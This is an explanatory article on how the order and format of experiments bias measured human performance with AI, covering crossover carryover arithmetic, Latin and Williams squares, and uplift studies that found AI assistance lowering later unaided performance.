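# How evaluation format and order affect measured human performance with and against AI

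## Why the order and format of a study matter when people are compared with AI

To measure how artificial intelligence affects human performance, researchers give an AI system to some people but not others, or give people and a machine the same task, and compare the scores. The format of such an experiment is who works under which condition, in what order, for how many rounds, and with or against whom. Format matters because people change during an experiment. Someone who has just spent an hour with an AI assistant may do the next task differently as a result, so their score can reflect that hour as well as the task.

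Psychologists, medical researchers and economists have studied how order and format affect a study's results for decades, and most of the vocabulary comes from them. AI researchers took up the problem late. In *A framework for rigorous evaluation of human performance*, Cowley, Natter and colleagues (2022) criticized machine learning for having no agreed way to test people in human–machine comparisons. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) still described a field with almost no established standards, and proposed 33 guidelines.

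### What the experiments are for

An uplift study measures how much access to an AI system changes people's performance on a task. It is usually a randomised controlled trial, in which researchers randomly assign who gets the AI, so on average the groups differ in nothing else. A benchmark, by contrast, tests the model alone on a fixed set of questions. The word "uplift" has no settled meaning. According to the same guidelines, the research organisation RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from AI, the UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to harmful tasks that bad actors might carry out, and OpenAI has used it for the improvement of one model version over another. The word also implies that the AI helps, although an uplift study can find that it did not. For this reason, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) call the term a misnomer in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, a set of interviews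 with 16 researchers who run such trials.

A persuasion trial measures how far a human or AI persuader changes listeners' answers, beliefs or attitudes. For example, participants might answer a quiz question after hearing an argument from a person or a chatbot, and the researcher compares how far, and in which direction, each persuader shifts their answers.

In a head-to-head comparison, people and an AI system do the same task, such as a chess match or an exam, and the researcher compares their results. This shows which did better under those conditions, but if the AI wins, it doesn't show how. *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines* (Ying, Collins and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes "human-level" performance, which means matching scores, from "human-like" performance, which means similar errors, uncertainty and spread of answers.

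A head-to-head comparison tests the human alone against the AI alone. Uplift is how much better the human does with the AI than without it. A model might outscore doctors on a set of cases and still add nothing when a doctor uses it, because the doctor overrules it when it is right. Since a head-to-head result is easy to mistake for an uplift result, *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) recommends that developers publish scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the human with the AI.

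### How researchers arrange the conditions

Suppose a law firm wants to know whether an AI assistant helps its paralegals summarise contracts.

In a between-subject design, each participant experiences only one condition. For example, half the paralegals summarise a contract with the assistant, half summarise it without, and the firm compares the two groups. This prevents one condition from affecting a participant's performance in another. However, some paralegals are far quicker than others, and this variation makes the assistant's effect harder to detect.

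A within-subject design removes much of that noise. Each paralegal summarises one contract with the assistant and another without it, and the firm compares the two summaries. List (2025), in *The Experimentalist Looks Within*, reports that in certain cases a between-subject design needs four to eight times as many people for an acceptable chance of detecting a real effect. Sometimes a within-subject design is unsuitable for the task. *Creating benchmarkable components to measure the quality of AI-enhanced developer tools* (2025), an experiment on programmers, used separate groups because it was designed to have the same task in both conditions, and programmers who have already solved a task cannot come to it fresh.

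Giving each paralegal two different contracts solves that problem but leaves the risk of a period effect, a change in performance that comes from time or position in the session, whatever the condition. With or without AI, a paralegal may finish the second contract faster because the form is now familiar, or slower because it is nearly lunchtime. If everyone works alone first and with the assistant second, the firm will credit the assistant with gains that came from practice. Ho and Min (2025), in *Causal Inference in Counterbalanced Within-Subjects Designs*, give the example of people who solve problems first in silence and then to music. Better scores in the second half could come from the music or from having done the first half.

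The usual remedy is a crossover design, a within-subject design that randomizes the order of conditions. Some paralegals work with the assistant first and then alone, and the rest do the reverse. Counterbalancing spreads the possible orders evenly across participants, so that equal numbers of paralegals start with and without the assistant, and practice favours neither condition. A firm testing three assistants and unaided work has four conditions and 24 possible orders. It would probably use a Latin square rather than all 24, which is a set of four orders in which each condition appears once in every position.

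Counterbalancing works well against period effects but is much less dependable against carryover, the effect of an earlier condition on performance in a later one. A paralegal who has watched the assistant put the termination clause first may keep doing so when working unaided. Another, having let the assistant do the reading, may handle the next contract carelessly. Working unaided first has a different effect on the later round, or none. Counterbalancing cancels these carryover effects only if they are equal on average in the two orders, which it does not ensure. The difference between them is the carryover gap, and it biases any estimate that pools both rounds. Shiyao Liu and Junni Zhang (2026) point out a partial safeguard in *Analyzing Within-Subject Experiments*, which is that the first round of a crossover remains a valid between-subject experiment because nobody has switched conditions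 yet.

Adding a second condition to a study can change how people judge the first. List retells an experiment by the economist Uri Gneezy in which people judged a car salesman who lied about a car's condition. The lie cost the buyer either $250 or $1,000 in repairs. Among people who read only the $250 version, 36% called the lie very unfair. Among people who read both versions, 18% said this of the $250 lie. Each design had only 50 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the share probably fell because a $250 lie looks smaller beside a $1,000 one.

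A washout is a pause meant to let the effect of the earlier condition wear off. The firm might leave a week between the contract a paralegal works on with the assistant and the one without. Drug researchers can set the length by how fast the body clears the drug. List finds no equivalent for economic experiments, and it is also unknown how quickly a habit picked up from an AI assistant fades. A longer pause won't undo anything lasting the paralegal has learned from the assistant, and it gives participants more time to drop out and other conditions more time to change between the two measurements.

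The unit of randomisation is what a study randomly assigns to a condition, such as a person, task, question or session. The firm could randomise by paralegal or by contract. If it randomises by contract, the same paralegal uses the assistant on some contracts and not on others. This yields many comparisons from few people, but it also puts the conditions minutes apart, when carryover is hardest to avoid. If paralegals in the same office share the assistant's answers, those assigned to work without it may still see them even when the firm randomises by paralegal, so the firm would do better to assign whole offices.

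Opponent mixing means that a participant faces several human or AI partners or opponents in one study. A paralegal might negotiate a mock contract against a colleague working alone, then against a colleague with an AI assistant, then against the AI alone, and would carry what they learned from each opponent into the next round.

### People remember, models restart

Most order and format effects can occur in any experiment on people, but comparisons with AI add an asymmetry. A person who answers forty questions remembers the earlier ones, works out what the examiner wants, gets tired and adapts to their partner or opponent. Researchers often restart a language model for each item, so it has no record of earlier questions unless they include one in its input. They can therefore control what a model carries over between questions in a way they can't with a person.

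People can change over the course of a study even when the task stays the same. In *Tailored to you* (2026), an experiment with repeated chatbot sessions, participants felt closer to the chatbot over time and rated it as more competent and more useful. This happened in every experimental group, which is consistent with a period effect. These are changes in perception rather than performance, but people who think better of an assistant may well rely on it more.

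Researchers can make the comparison more even by also testing humans without exposure to earlier items. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) gave each participant a single experimental sentence and one question about it, to prevent fatigue and learning. With ten people per item, the study needed 5,380 participants. This design is affordable when a session lasts under two minutes, but infeasible for a task that takes a day.

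The other way is to give the model a history, which the researcher then has to choose. Tan, Prystawski and colleagues (2025), in *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, used transcripts of a game in which one player describes an abstract shape and the others pick it out of twelve. Over six rounds, the players settle on private nicknames for the shapes. New human participants and four fairly small open-weight models then had to identify the shapes from the transcripts. Without earlier trials, the models scored only slightly above the 8% expected from guessing, far behind the people, who did well from the start. When given the preceding trials from the same game, the models climbed to about 80%, but with trials from other games they reached only 30 to 50%. The models also did better when the earlier trials were in reverse order than when they were shuffled, while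 people did not.

The size of the human lead in this game depends on how many rounds the researcher supplies, and no number is neutral. The feedback was also unequal, since the models saw the correct answer to every earlier trial, whereas the people learned only whether they had been right. Tan and colleagues accept that this may explain part of the difference in performance.

Restarting a model does not guarantee that it stays the same, because its provider can update it between sessions without telling anyone. A researcher whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed had planned a cybersecurity study around a public model that later, under the same name, began refusing far more requests. Fixing the model version for the length of the study would prevent this, but it requires the provider's cooperation. Without that cooperation, the model can change while participants in a months-long study are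 still learning to use it.

### A wrong answer or a different question

Statisticians call the effect a study is meant to estimate its "estimand." A study's format can bias the estimate, which is an error. It can also change the estimand, in which case two studies can disagree even though both are accurate, because they estimate different effects.

*From Overload to Convergence* (2026) shows how a fixed order could bias a comparison. In this experiment, 32 people negotiated rental terms with an AI, first using a plain interface and then one with a visual decision aid. The study counterbalanced the number of issues under negotiation but deliberately kept the order of the interfaces fixed. The paper's rationale was that a fixed order was more rigorous for its question. It may have been, but the practice everyone gained in the first half makes it harder to tell how much the aid adds, and testing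 more people in the same order would not solve this problem.

The effect of practice can also be worth measuring. An AI company researcher told Paskov and colleagues that a complete novice would probably show little uplift, but that the same person might show a good deal after six months of learning to use AI. Another interviewee wanted studies to distinguish how well people use AI for a task now from how well they would do after becoming much better at using it. A first-encounter trial measures the former but provides little evidence about the latter. The programmers' experiment was explicitly designed to measure the effect on users already familiar with the AI features, so it exposed participants to those features beforehand.

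The number of opponents also affects the result. Someone who plays the same AI twenty times may find a weakness that twenty people playing it once each would all miss. The win rate from single games measures how the AI does against people who are new to it, while the win rate from repeated games measures how it does against someone who has had a chance to study it. A reader who confuses the two will misinterpret the result even if the experiment was sound.

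The same event can invalidate a comparison or only change what it measures. Paskov and colleagues explain that if a model update reaches some participants and not others at the same time, the comparison is no longer sound. If it reaches everyone alike, the comparison may still be sound, but it now describes a system that changed during the study instead of one fixed model. Ho and Min note that carryover can itself be the object of interest, as in studies that ask which of two teaching methods should come first. Similarly, a firm deciding whether new paralegals should learn the job before or after they get the assistant would want to measure the carryover rather than remove it.

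The choices that decide which of these things happens are mostly mundane:

- Order: whether people meet the AI before or after they work without it, and whether chance decides.
- Number of rounds: a single encounter, or enough of them for practice, boredom and adaptation to set in.
- Pause: minutes, weeks or nothing between one condition and the next.
- Feedback: whether participants learn the right answer, only whether they were right, or neither.
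- Time limit: five seconds to answer a question, as in the sentence experiment, is a real constraint on a person and may be none on a model.
- Partner mix: one opponent throughout, or several, and whether participants know which are human.
- What participants may decline: a task, a session or the AI itself, since every refusal changes whose performance goes into the average.

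## The arithmetic of a crossover trial when AI use leaves a trace

Suppose the law firm runs its crossover with 40 paralegals, twenty in each order. A partner marks every summary out of 100 without knowing who had help. Four quantities determine the average marks:

- *t* is the AI gain, the marks the assistant adds while a paralegal is using it. The firm wants to know this number.
- *p* is the period effect, the marks everyone gains or loses by being in the second round.
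- *a* is the carryover after AI, the change in an unaided second summary because the paralegal used the assistant for the first.
- *n* is the carryover after unaided work, the change in an assisted second summary because the paralegal wrote the first one alone.

If *m* is the average unaided mark in the first round, the two groups score as follows.

| Order | First round | Second round | AI mark minus unaided mark |
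|---|---|---|---|
| AI first | *m* + *t* | *m* + *p* + *a* | *t* − *p* − *a* |
| Unaided first | *m* | *m* + *p* + *t* + *n* | *t* + *p* + *n* |

Practice counts against the assistant in the top row, where the unaided summary came second, and in its favour in the bottom row. Averaging the two differences gives

((*t* − *p* − *a*) + (*t* + *p* + *n*)) / 2 = *t* + (*n* − *a*) / 2

The period effect cancels, but half the difference between the carryovers, (*n* − *a*)/2, stays in the estimate. Shiyao Liu and Zhang derive the same formula without assuming that everyone gains equally from the treatment or has the same carryover.

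Suppose unaided paralegals average 50 in the first round, the assistant adds 20 points, and practice adds 5. Using the assistant makes paralegals careless with the next contract, which lowers their score by 8 points, so *a* = −8. Working unaided first has no such effect, so *n* = 0. The AI-first group scores 70 and then 47, a difference of 23. The other group scores 50 and then 75, a difference of 25. The crossover estimate is the average of the two differences, 24.

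Comparing only the first-round scores, 70 and 50, gives the true gain of 20 points. A firm that had everyone work unaided first would report a gain of 25, because practice adds 5 points. Counterbalancing removed that 5-point error but introduced a different error of 4 points, so in this example it brought the estimate only one point closer to the true gain.

The direction of the bias depends on what people carry over. If the paralegals had instead learned something from the assistant that raised their scores on the next unaided contract by 8 points, the crossover estimate would be 16. When the true gain is small, the estimate can have the wrong sign. If an assistant raised scores by 2 points while in use but taught people enough to raise their later unaided scores by 8, the estimate would be −2, and the firm would conclude that the assistant does harm.

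Whether *p* cancels also depends on how the analyst averages. If dropout left 10 paralegals in the AI-first order and 30 in the other, the average over all 40 people would be 24.5, because practice no longer cancels. Averaging the two groups' means gives 24 regardless of group size. Shiyao Liu and Zhang show that common shortcuts, including the paired t-test, average over people, and they recommend a regression that estimates the effect separately in each round. This regression corrects the weights but doesn't remove any bias from who dropped out.

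A harder problem is that other explanations fit the same marks. If nothing carried over, but fatigue lowered everyone's second-round mark by 3 points and the assistant added 28 points for someone who had already done one contract, the four averages would again be 70, 47, 50 and 75. The figure of 24 would then be correct for a different quantity, the average gain over two rounds. Ho and Min point out that in a two-round crossover nobody is observed under the same condition twice. A third group that worked unaided in both rounds would help distinguish these explanations. It should average about 55 in the second round if the AI-first group has been made careless, and about 47 if everyone is tired.

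### What the design saves

Researchers accept these risks because the crossover needs far fewer people. Let σ be the standard deviation of the marks in each round and *r* the correlation between a person's two marks. In a two-group trial with *N* people split equally, the estimated gain has a variance of 4σ²/*N*. In a crossover with *N* people, each person contributes the difference between their two marks. This difference has a variance of 2σ²(1 − *r*), so the average of the two group means has a variance of 2σ²(1 − *r*)/*N*. For equal precision, the crossover therefore needs (1 − *r*)/2 times as many people as the two-group trial.

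The formula divides by two because each participant supplies two marks. It includes the factor 1 − *r* because subtracting one mark from the other removes stable differences between people, such as skill as a paralegal. At *r* = 0.6, a crossover trial needs one fifth as many participants as a two-group trial, so 40 people instead of 200.

The number of participants a crossover saves depends on *r*, and 0.6 may be too high for a real study. Shiyao Liu and Zhang recovered the corresponding figure for 30 outcomes from published survey experiments and found a median of 0.27, with nine in ten below 0.54. At 0.27, a crossover needs 36% of the participants, still a large reduction. Performance on skilled work may be more stable than answers to survey questions, but this will vary with the task.

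A crossover trial can also help show which people are responsible for an average effect, which a two-group trial can't. List gives an example from an earlier experiment in which men and women bargained with the same sports card dealers. Counting only the first buyer each of six dealers met, the dealers quoted women $1.67 more than men on average. Counting both buyers for every dealer, the difference was $10, and three of the six dealers had quoted the woman a higher price. In an uplift study, the same kind of comparison could help show whether the AI helps everyone a little or a few people a lot, although a single pair of marks per person is a noisy guide to that.

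Whether the firm would get a more accurate estimate from the full crossover or from the first round alone depends on how many paralegals take part. Suppose marks have a standard deviation of 20 points and *r* is 0.6. With 40 people, the standard error is 2.8 points for the crossover and 6.3 for the first round alone. The crossover estimate is biased by 4 points but will still typically be closer to the true effect. Its root-mean-square error, which counts both bias and noise, is 4.9 points, against 6.3 for the first round. At 80 people the two are equally accurate. Beyond that the first round is more accurate, because recruiting more people reduces the noise but not the bias.

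A large crossover can therefore be more misleading than a small one. As the trial grows, its confidence interval, the range meant to contain the true effect 95% of the time, narrows around 24 and eventually excludes 20 almost every time.

### Why testing for carryover rarely helps

The obvious response is to estimate the carryover gap from the data before trusting the pooled result. Scores were 28 points higher with the assistant than without it in the second round (75 against 47) and 20 points higher in the first, a gap of 8 points. Adding up each group's marks over the two rounds gives the same gap, with totals of 125 for the unaided-first group and 117 for the AI-first group.

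The carryover test is less precise because it compares one group of people with another. The estimate of the AI gain subtracts one of each paralegal's marks from the other, which removes differences in ability between paralegals. The carryover test adds the two marks, so it counts those differences twice. The estimated gap between the groups has a variance of 8σ²(1 + *r*)/*N*, which is 4(1 + *r*)/(1 − *r*) times the variance of the estimated AI gain. At *r* = 0.6, that is 16 times the variance, or four times the standard error. A higher *r* makes the crossover more beneficial but the carryover test less precise.

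With 40 paralegals, the gap of 8 points has a standard error of 11.3, so a test at the usual 5% level would detect it about one time in nine. More generally, suppose a crossover with *r* = 0.6 has an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size. If there is no real effect and a carryover gap produces an apparent effect of that size, the carryover test will miss the gap about seven times in ten.

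Shiyao Liu and Zhang compare the carryover test with the plain first-round comparison in a survey experiment of 453 people, who rated government spending described either as "welfare" or as "assistance to the poor". The first round alone had an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.20 on a three-point scale, while the carryover test needed a gap of 0.34 for the same chance. They argue that a study large enough for a trustworthy carryover test is large enough to use the first round alone, so it doesn't need the crossover's extra precision. Their argument assumes that the carryover gap is no larger than the treatment effect, because they treat carryover as a weakened remnant of that effect. That is reasonable for the wording of a survey question. It is less safe for an AI assistant, which might help little with one contract but still change how someone works afterward.

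Medical statisticians faced the same problem in drug trials. In 1965 the biostatistician James Grizzle proposed what became the standard two-stage analysis of a crossover. The analyst first tests for unequal carryover, then reports only the first round if the test detects any and pools both rounds otherwise.

In 1989 the statistician P. R. Freeman showed that this procedure's confidence intervals contain the true effect less often than they should, even when there is no carryover gap. The shortfall is considerably larger when there is one. According to Shiyao Liu and Zhang, Freeman judged the procedure too misleading for practical use.

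The procedure fails even without carryover. Suppose the assistant adds 20 points, but by chance the paralegals who start with it are 15 points better than the rest. The first round shows an AI gain of 35 and the second a gain of 5. Pooling them gives the correct 20, because each person serves as his or her own comparison. But the test shows a "carryover gap" of −30, so the analyst discards the pooled estimate and reports the first-round 35. The chance imbalance that triggers the test also distorts the first-round estimate. At *r* = 0.6 the correlation between the estimated gap and the first-round estimate is about −0.9, so a false alarm usually leaves the analyst with a distorted estimate.

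For the welfare experiment, Shiyao Liu and Zhang calculate that a nominal 95% interval from the two-stage procedure would contain the true effect 92% of the time with no gap, but only 43% of the time with a gap of 0.19, about two thirds the size of the estimated effect. In a second calculation, with a fixed gap taken from a later replication, coverage falls to about 37% as the sample grows. It recovers only once the test rejects nearly every time, when the procedure is in effect a two-group trial that costs more to run.

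### Asymmetric transfer

Psychologists call unequal carryover "asymmetric transfer". The psychologist E. C. Poulton warned about within-subject designs in general in 1973 and 1974, because a condition's effect often changes when participants also experience other conditions. Poulton thought researchers should ordinarily avoid such designs or support them with between-subject results.

Greenwald (1976), in *Within-Subjects Designs*, accepted much of this but rejected the conclusion. Greenwald agreed with Poulton that counterbalancing can fail. Traces of one drug may interfere with the next but not the other way round, and then no arrangement of orders will cancel the interference. The firm's careless paralegals are an example of this asymmetry.

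Practice can cause the same problem. In Greenwald's example, people take a test of hand–eye coordination under three levels of noise, which may disturb beginners and experts to different degrees. Researchers who want to measure the effect on beginners can use separate groups, because in a crossover each person is a beginner only in the first condition. To measure the effect on experts, they can train people until they stop improving and then run the crossover. To see how the effect changes with practice, they can keep each person in one condition and test them repeatedly. Uplift studies can use the same designs.

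Greenwald disagreed with Poulton mainly over whether between-subject designs should be the standard for judging within-subject ones. A participant who sees only one condition is also in a particular context, which may be unnatural. People usually read persuasive messages from several sources close together, as on a newspaper's opinion pages, so an experiment on trustworthy and untrustworthy sources may be more realistic if each participant sees both.

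The crossover's result needs careful reading even when applied to paralegals who also switch back and forth, using an assistant for some contracts and not others. If the carryover does not build up, their firm will find that assisted summaries score about 28 points higher than unaided ones, which is the second-round figure. Eight of those points are there because the assistant made the unaided work worse. A manager who treated all 28 points as the benefit of buying the assistant would be counting that damage in its favour.

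### More than two conditions

With four conditions, order matters in a new way because a researcher can choose which condition follows which. If A, B and C are rival assistants and D is unaided work, the simplest Latin square shifts the sequence by one each time: ABCD, BCDA, CDAB, DABC. This balances practice effects, but B comes directly after A in three of the four orders, and C and D never do.

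Suppose A lowers people's scores by 8 points on whatever they do next, and no other condition affects the one after it. B's average falls by 6 points, while the averages for C and D don't change. The firm will then underestimate B by 6 points relative to C because of A's effect on the scores that follow it.

In 1949 the statistician E. J. Williams published squares that avoid this. One for four conditions is ABDC, BCAD, CDBA, DACB. Each condition still appears once in every position, and now also follows every other condition exactly once. The harm from A falls equally on B, C and D, at 2 points each, so comparisons among those three are fair. A still looks 2 points too good compared with them, because it never follows itself. One square is enough for an even number of conditions, but Williams's method takes two for an odd number, so three conditions need all six possible orders.

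A Williams design also lets the analyst estimate carryover from the same participants, by comparing performance on B after A with performance on B after other conditions, and then subtract it. This works if carryover lasts only one round and is the same whatever condition comes next. Both assumptions are debatable for AI assistance. For example, a paralegal made careless by one assistant may make mistakes when working unaided that another assistant might catch.

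With only two conditions, a Williams design adds nothing, because the two orders of an ordinary crossover already form one. A third round does help. If one group works with AI, then unaided twice, and the other works unaided, then with AI twice, everyone repeats a condition and the analyst can look for carryover within each person. However, the study takes longer, which leaves more time for fatigue and dropout.

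### Should researchers pool both rounds?

The recent argument has mostly taken place in political science. Clifford, Sheagley and Piston (2021), in *Increasing Precision without Altering Treatment Effects*, compared designs in six studies and found that measuring people more than once tended to give the same results as measuring them once, with much better precision. They encouraged researchers to adopt repeated measures, and by January 2025, 88 studies had cited the paper solely to justify doing so.

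"Repeated measures" here includes both within-subject designs and pre-post designs, in which people answer a question before and after a single treatment. Only one of the six studies was within-subject, so the paper offers little support for the 33 papers that Shiyao Liu and Zhang list as citing it for a within-subject design.

Jordan, Ollerenshaw and Trexler (2025), in *Repeated Measure Designs are Superior for (Most) Experimental Survey Research Applications*, ran a much larger check, fielding each of six classic survey experiments, three of them within-subject, in three samples totalling 13,163 American adults. For each experiment, they randomly assigned respondents to be measured once or twice. The effect was smaller with repeated measurement in 16 of the 18 comparisons. In the welfare experiment, it was 20% to 33% smaller, depending on the sample. Most of the 16 differences were not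 statistically significant individually, but chance is unlikely to explain so many in the same direction. In one sample, however, the effect of a drug clinic's distance on support for it was 77% larger with repeated measurement.

One possible explanation is that people try to keep their second answer consistent with their first. In the two-period model, a high answer under the treatment then raises the next one (*a* is positive), a low answer under the control lowers the next one (*n* is negative), and the estimate shrinks. A paralegal who keeps using the assistant's template would also shrink the estimate in an AI trial. Carelessness would enlarge it, so an AI researcher can't infer from the surveys whether to expect an estimate that is too small or too large.

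Jordan and colleagues still recommended repeated measures, because on average the shrinkage was small compared with the gain in precision. But they became slightly more cautious. They favoured the designs in "most" research applications in the first version of their abstract, and changed this to "many" in the revised version, titled *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*.

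Ho and Min do not advocate counterbalanced within-subject designs for estimating average effects, because researchers can rarely verify beforehand that carryover will be equal. They would use them only when recruitment leaves little choice. Diaz and Rossiter (2026), in *Balancing Precision and Retention in Experimental Design*, note that the promised precision assumes the design doesn't reduce the number of participants. A trial that asks busy professionals to return for a second session may well lose some.

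List thinks the answer depends on the type of within-subject design, and sorts the types by how believable their three assumptions are: everyone stays to the end, outcomes don't drift with time, and the effect of a treatment doesn't outlast it. In an "overt" design, participants can see the conditions change, as in the car salesman experiment, and the last assumption is at risk. In an "epochal" design, a long gap separates the conditions. List's example is a study of what online grocery customers would pay to offset carbon emissions, which found about €16 a tonne from their purchases and €200 from a survey ten or eleven months later. The delay makes carryover unlikely but has the drawbacks of any long washout. In a "stealth" design, participants don't notice the treatment, like the card dealers, who were used to seeing new customers. List would always choose a within-subject design in that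 case.

By this classification, most uplift crossovers are overt, because people know whether they have an AI assistant. A washout of several months would make a crossover epochal, but would not necessarily remove all carryover. Ren, Huang and colleagues (2026) caution in *Assessing Subgroup Heterogeneity in Carryover Effects* that residual effects can survive a washout when the outcome reflects behaviour. Medical imaging studies use washouts so that readers forget particular scans, which is easier than forgetting a way of working.

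Shiyao Liu and Zhang come down in favour of within-subject designs, on condition that researchers stop using the carryover test to decide whether to pool. They should instead argue from knowledge of the subject that the gap is small, and report how large it would have to be to overturn the result. For a pooled estimate with a t-statistic (the estimate divided by its standard error) of size |*T*|, the smallest gap that would remove significance at the 5% level is

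2 × (1 − 1.96/|*T*|) × the pooled estimate

The firm's estimate of 24 has a standard error of 2.8, so *T* is about 8.5 and the critical gap is 37 points. It is implausible that one session with an assistant makes a paralegal 37 points worse on the next contract, so the firm can be confident that the assistant helps, even though its estimate of the benefit is 4 points too high.

In the eight political science papers where the calculation was possible, the absolute size of the estimated gap averaged 35% of the pooled effect. Overturning the results would have required an average gap of 117%. This is reassuring about published surveys, but less so about small studies. In the smallest study, with 24 people, a gap of 43% would have been enough to overturn the result, and the estimated gap was 52%. The result survived because the gap ran in the direction that shrinks an effect. Many trials of AI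 assistance are closer in size to this study than to a national survey.

They also advise collecting the second round in most cases, since it is usually inexpensive. A firm should choose either the first-round or the pooled estimate as its main one in advance, and publish the other beside it. Choosing after seeing both would be similar to Grizzle's procedure.

The sensitivity analysis supports a conclusion about whether the AI helps. But a firm comparing the assistant's price with its benefit needs to know the size of the gain, which requires the value of *a*. Researchers can measure *a* by taking the AI away partway through and comparing people who had it with people who never did.

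## Fraction problems with the AI taken away

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with 1,222 people recruited online, that compared people whose AI assistance was taken away with people who never had it. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems in about 13 minutes. For the first 12 problems, the AI group had a chat assistant in a sidebar, running OpenAI's GPT-5, while the control group worked alone. The assistant already had each problem and its solution, so people could get the answer by typing "answer?". The sidebar then disappeared without warning, and both groups worked on the same three test problems unaided.

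The AI group solved 57% of the test problems and the control group solved 74%. The AI group also skipped more of them, 20% compared with 11%. Pay did not depend on right answers and there was no penalty for skipping, so the researchers treat a skip as a sign of giving up. Because they scored skips as wrong, the extra skipping could account for up to about half of the 17-point gap.

### Who the exclusion rule removed

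The 17-point gap is an unreliable estimate of the AI's effect. The researchers excluded anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. They intended the second rule to remove people who couldn't do basic fractions, and in the control group it did. But in the AI group, someone who couldn't add two fractions could ask the assistant and pass. The exclusions removed 43 of 163 control participants (26%) but only 6 of 191 AI participants (3%). The control group therefore lost many of its weakest members before the comparison, while the AI group kept nearly all of its own.

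Excluding these 49 people could matter a great deal. In the extreme case, where they would have failed every test problem, putting them back would lower the control group to about 54% and the AI group to about 55%, and the gap would be gone. If they had solved one test problem in five, a gap of 4 points would remain.

Grace Liu and colleagues acknowledge the problem and designed their second experiment to fix it. The 667 new participants first took a pretest of three easy problems, before anyone had the assistant, and the researchers dropped those who solved none. This and the attention check removed 11.7% of the AI group and 12.9% of the control group. The AI group then worked through 11 problems with the assistant, and the control group did so without it. On the test problems that followed, the AI group solved 71% and the control group 77%. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from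 about 1 to 12 points. The AI group again skipped more problems, 10% against 7%, but chance could easily produce a difference that small. Among people who had solved all three pretest problems, about 140 in each group, the gap in solved problems was 7 points.

A deficit remains, at about a third of its original size. The exclusion rule may not explain all of the shrinkage, because the second experiment changed other things too. For example, control participants now had a sidebar of worked examples that was removed at the same time as the assistant, so both groups lost a form of help before the test.

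The groups still differed in their instructions, which urged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, and encouraged the AI group to use the AI. Someone who already has written working in front of them has an advantage on the last three problems. If that helped the control group, some of the 6 points came from the instructions rather than from the assistant.

The third experiment replaced fractions with reading-comprehension questions taken from practice material for the SAT, the American college admissions test. Its 201 participants answered one pretest question, then five with or without the assistant, then three unaided. After exclusions, the AI group got 76% of the unaided questions right and the control group 89%. The AI group skipped 8% and the control group 1%, with any answer given in under five seconds counted as a skip. Because the analysis included only 168 people,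 the interval for the 13-point gap is wide, from about 3 to 22 points. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the effect exists outside arithmetic than of how large it is.

### Direct answers and hints

At the end of the second experiment, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they had mainly got answers from it directly, 27% had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% had not used it. On the test, the people who took direct answers solved 65% of the problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints, 77% for the control group, and 89% for those who had not used the assistant.

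Participants chose how to use the assistant, so these results don't establish that asking for answers is harmful or that asking for hints is safe. People who ignored the assistant scored 12 points higher than the control group, even though both groups worked unaided, so the assistant's help can't explain the gap. People who turn down answers are probably keener or more able than average, and people who take them are probably less so.

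The groups' pretest scores did not differ significantly, but the groups may still have differed in ability or willingness to persist, because three easy problems measure ability only crudely and persistence even less well. To find out whether hints are safer, researchers would have to assign some people an assistant that gives only hints.

### What a six-point deficit does to a crossover

Nobody in these experiments switched from unaided work to AI, so they were not crossovers, but they do provide a value for *a*, the carryover after AI, in the formula for a crossover's bias, (*n* − *a*)/2. If *a* is −6 points, as in the second experiment, and *n* is zero, a crossover would overestimate the AI's benefit by 3 points.

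Setting *n* to zero assumes that practising alone raises a later AI-assisted score by exactly as much as it would raise a later unaided one. This is a substantial assumption, because the control group had just practised alone on 11 problems. The 6 points are the difference between practising with AI and practising without it, so they don't show whether the AI made people worse or whether the control group improved and the AI group did not.

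Suppose the effect came entirely from missed practice, so working alone adds 6 points to the next round and taking answers from the assistant adds nothing. If the practice also adds 6 points to work done with the AI, the crossover overstates the AI's benefit by 3 points, as before. But if the assistant supplies every answer, the user's own skill may not matter. In that case, people who worked alone first gain nothing from the practice when they switch to the AI, *n* is −6 rather than zero, and the bias vanishes. This seems closer to the truth for fraction problems when the assistant gives the solution on request. The 3-point figure fits tasks in which a skilled person still gets more out of the AI than an unskilled one, which probably includes most professional work.

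### Carryover in a classroom and in code

Participants with nothing at stake might give up more easily than people who care about the result. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, found a deficit when scores counted towards students' grades. They ran four 90-minute mathematics sessions with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school, and randomised by classroom. In each session a teacher reviewed a topic, students practised with or without an AI tutor built on GPT-4, and everyone sat an exam without help. Each exam problem closely resembled one of the practice problems.

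An earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, gives the scores as fractions of full marks. Students with a tutor resembling ordinary ChatGPT scored 13.7 points out of 100 higher than the control group in practice and 5.4 points lower in the exam, where the control group averaged 32. A second tutor had the correct solutions and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was told to give hints without revealing the answer. It raised practice scores by 36.1 points but barely changed exam scores, which were 0.4 points lower.

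This is better evidence about hints than the self-reports, because the researchers decided which tutor each classroom got. But it doesn't isolate the effect of the hints, since the second tutor was also far more accurate. The plain tutor was right only 51% of the time when asked for the answer to a practice problem. Bastani and colleagues still attribute the exam deficit mainly to students using the tutor as a crutch rather than to its mistakes.

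A crossover version of the same comparison, with *n* again zero, would have put the plain tutor's benefit at 16.4 points instead of 13.7, overstating it by about a fifth. The estimate for the hint-giving tutor would have been almost exactly right. The bias therefore depends on how the AI behaves as well as on the task, so a crossover study comparing two assistants could favour the one that leaves people worse prepared.

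In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 mostly junior software engineers to write two features with an unfamiliar Python library, with or without an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. According to Anthropic, the AI company behind the study, the AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%. The AI group finished the coding task about two minutes sooner, but the difference was not statistically significant.

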